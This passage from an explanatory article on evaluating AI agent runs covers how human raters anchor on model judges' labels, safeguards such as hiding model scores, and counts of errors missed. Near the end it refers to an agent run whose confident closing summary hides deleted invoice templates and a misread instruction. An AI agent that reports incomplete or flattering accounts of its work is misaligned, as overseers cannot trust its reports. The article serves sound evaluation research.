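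The suggestions also made the models look more accurate when Schroeder and colleagues evaluated them against the resulting labels. Suppose that people would independently agree with a model on 70% of labels, and that people who see the model's label adopt it in a third of the remaining cases. Measured agreement rises to 80%, although the model has not improved.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's labels for tables of emissions data, a task with correct answers. They showed a weak tendency to report too few errors. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they left fewer mistakes uncorrected. The accuracy of the AI's first three tables did not affect how people handled the next seven, so opening a batch of agent runs with a few bad labels may not make raters more careful.

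### Safeguards against anchoring

Kaleidoscope, the evaluation tool that Tan and colleagues built for public-sector applications in Singapore, shows reviewers a model's proposed label and highlights the evidence. To encourage reviewers to consider the alternatives, it makes them pick a label from the full list instead of approving or rejecting the proposal. They can still pick the proposed label without reading anything. Tan and colleagues tried the tool with eight users for three weeks and collected their opinions, but didn't measure whether requiring a choice from the full list reduced errors.

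The tool then uses the human labels to decide which model judges are good enough to score the remaining answers. If reviewers have anchored on a model's proposals, judges similar to that model will pass this check more easily. The threshold is also low, at a macro F1 of 0.5. Macro F1 is an average over the labels that reflects both false alarms and misses. With two equally common labels, random guessing would score about 0.5.

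A stronger safeguard is to hide the model's score until the person has recorded their own. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check automated grades for answers to business-school cases. Three experienced graders each wrote their own checklist and graded the answer before they saw the automated checklist and grade.

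On the ten answers that all three graders scored, the human and automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54, and the model's scores were 6.4 percentage points higher on average. Only 40% of the human scores were within ten points of the automated one. But once the graders had seen the automated scores, they called 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. They may have been right to accept more than one score for an open question, since their own scores were within ten points of each other only 47% of the time. Still, asking only whether the automated score was acceptable would have revealed very little of this disagreement.

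Since every grader followed the same procedure, the study can't show how much anchoring the delay prevented. An experiment could randomly assign raters of agent runs to see a model's score before or after giving their own, with some of the model's scores deliberately wrong.

### What changed after students saw a model's diagnosis

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with a model's help and once without. The model was deliberately imperfect and matched the public labels for 70% of the images. In the session with the model, the experiment recorded students' diagnoses before they saw the model's answer and again afterwards, when they could change their minds.

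Accuracy against the public labels was 60.4% without the model and 65.3% with it. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and found 23 too ambiguous to label. On the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without the model and 80.8% with it, but the difference was not significant in the main analysis.

| Reference labels | Wrong diagnoses corrected after seeing the model's | Correct diagnoses spoiled |
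|---|---|---|
| Public labels, 50 images | 184 | 59 |
| Panel's labels, 27 clear images | 61 | 40 |

Most of the apparent benefit came from the ambiguous images, where the model moved students towards the public labels. The model had learned from labels in the same collection. The panel was also an imperfect standard because its members often disagreed, and Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the model and the public labels shared a tendency to miss disease in this set. Even so, projects that train a judge on their own raters' labels may overstate how much it helps those raters if they measure the benefit against similar labels.

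Projects that rate agent runs could also record each rater's score before and after the rater sees the model's answer, then count how many ratings change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. To do this, they would need reference scores produced without the model.

### Is checking a critique easier than rating a run?

In *Counsel*, Pisupati and colleagues had people check a model's criticisms of single steps. The raters decided whether each criticism was right, pointed to a real error but explained it badly, or should not have been made. Agreement on 15 runs that all three raters checked was about 0.78 (alpha).

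This level of agreement about critiques is no higher than some results for whole runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled 100 complete runs, with a kappa of 0.78. The tasks and labels differed, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think that people agree more about critiques than about success. Checking a suggested error is probably easier than finding one, since the raters for *LongRCA Bench* often disagreed about which step was decisive.

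Some of the agreement in *Counsel* could come from three people reading the same persuasive explanation. Still, of 1,131 criticisms, the raters accepted only 555 in full. They faulted the explanation in 289 and rejected 287.

The raters never searched the unflagged steps for errors, but because three judges examined the same runs, the published counts still show that some errors were missed. The raters confirmed an error at 362 of the steps that GPT-OSS-120B flagged with high reasoning effort, and at 216 of those that Qwen3 flagged. Qwen3 must therefore have missed at least 146 errors, or 40% of those GPT-OSS-120B found. A project that checked only the flags would still have preferred Qwen3, because 87% of its flags pointed to a real error, compared with 84% for GPT-OSS-120B.

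### When a model removes, adds or hides an error

Suppose each of 200 runs contains one quiet mistake, and a person and a model would each find half of the mistakes. Suppose also that when the model reads first, the person confirms 95% of its correct flags.

| Arrangement | Mistakes found | Runs on which person and model agree |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 100 | – |
| Independent ratings, unrelated misses | 150 | 50% |
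| Independent ratings, identical misses | 100 | 100% |
| Model first, person finds 20% of what it missed | 115 | 88% |
| Model first, person checks only its flags | 95 | 98% |

A model judge removes the most human error when it misses different things from the person, neither sees the other's score first, and someone settles disagreements by rereading the transcript. If only one of them noticed a deletion, averaging their scores would give it half the weight it should have. In Ma and colleagues' sample, the model judge and the majority of the experts disagreed on 14 of 100 runs, so rereading those 14 would take far less time than rating all 100 again. In 12 of the 14, the experts passed the run and the model failed it. The model may have been too strict on some of these and caught mistakes the experts missed on others, and only rereading the transcripts could show which.

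A model adds error when its strictness or false alarms affect the human's score, or when raters stop looking beyond its flags. In the last row of the table, the person finds slightly fewer mistakes than they would have found alone. The fewer mistakes the model finds, the more the person must find to match their result without help. If the model finds only 30% of the mistakes, for example, the person must still find about 31% of the rest.

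A person and a model judge, like two human raters, can miss the same error when the same thing misleads them both, such as a confident closing summary. A project can estimate how often this happens by planting mistakes in the runs. If the person and the model each miss half of the planted mistakes independently, about a quarter should get past both of them. If 40% do, the second reading is much less useful than their separate results suggest. Rereading only the runs on which they disagree would never reveal these shared misses, so a project should also reread a random sample of the runs on which they agree.

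A model judge can also work from different evidence than the human rater. For the shop run, the model could read the transcript without the closing summary and get a list of every file the agent changed, which would show the missing invoice templates. This would not help with step 8 if the model also took "withdrawn consent" to mean "closed their account". To catch that mistake, someone has to ask the shop owner.
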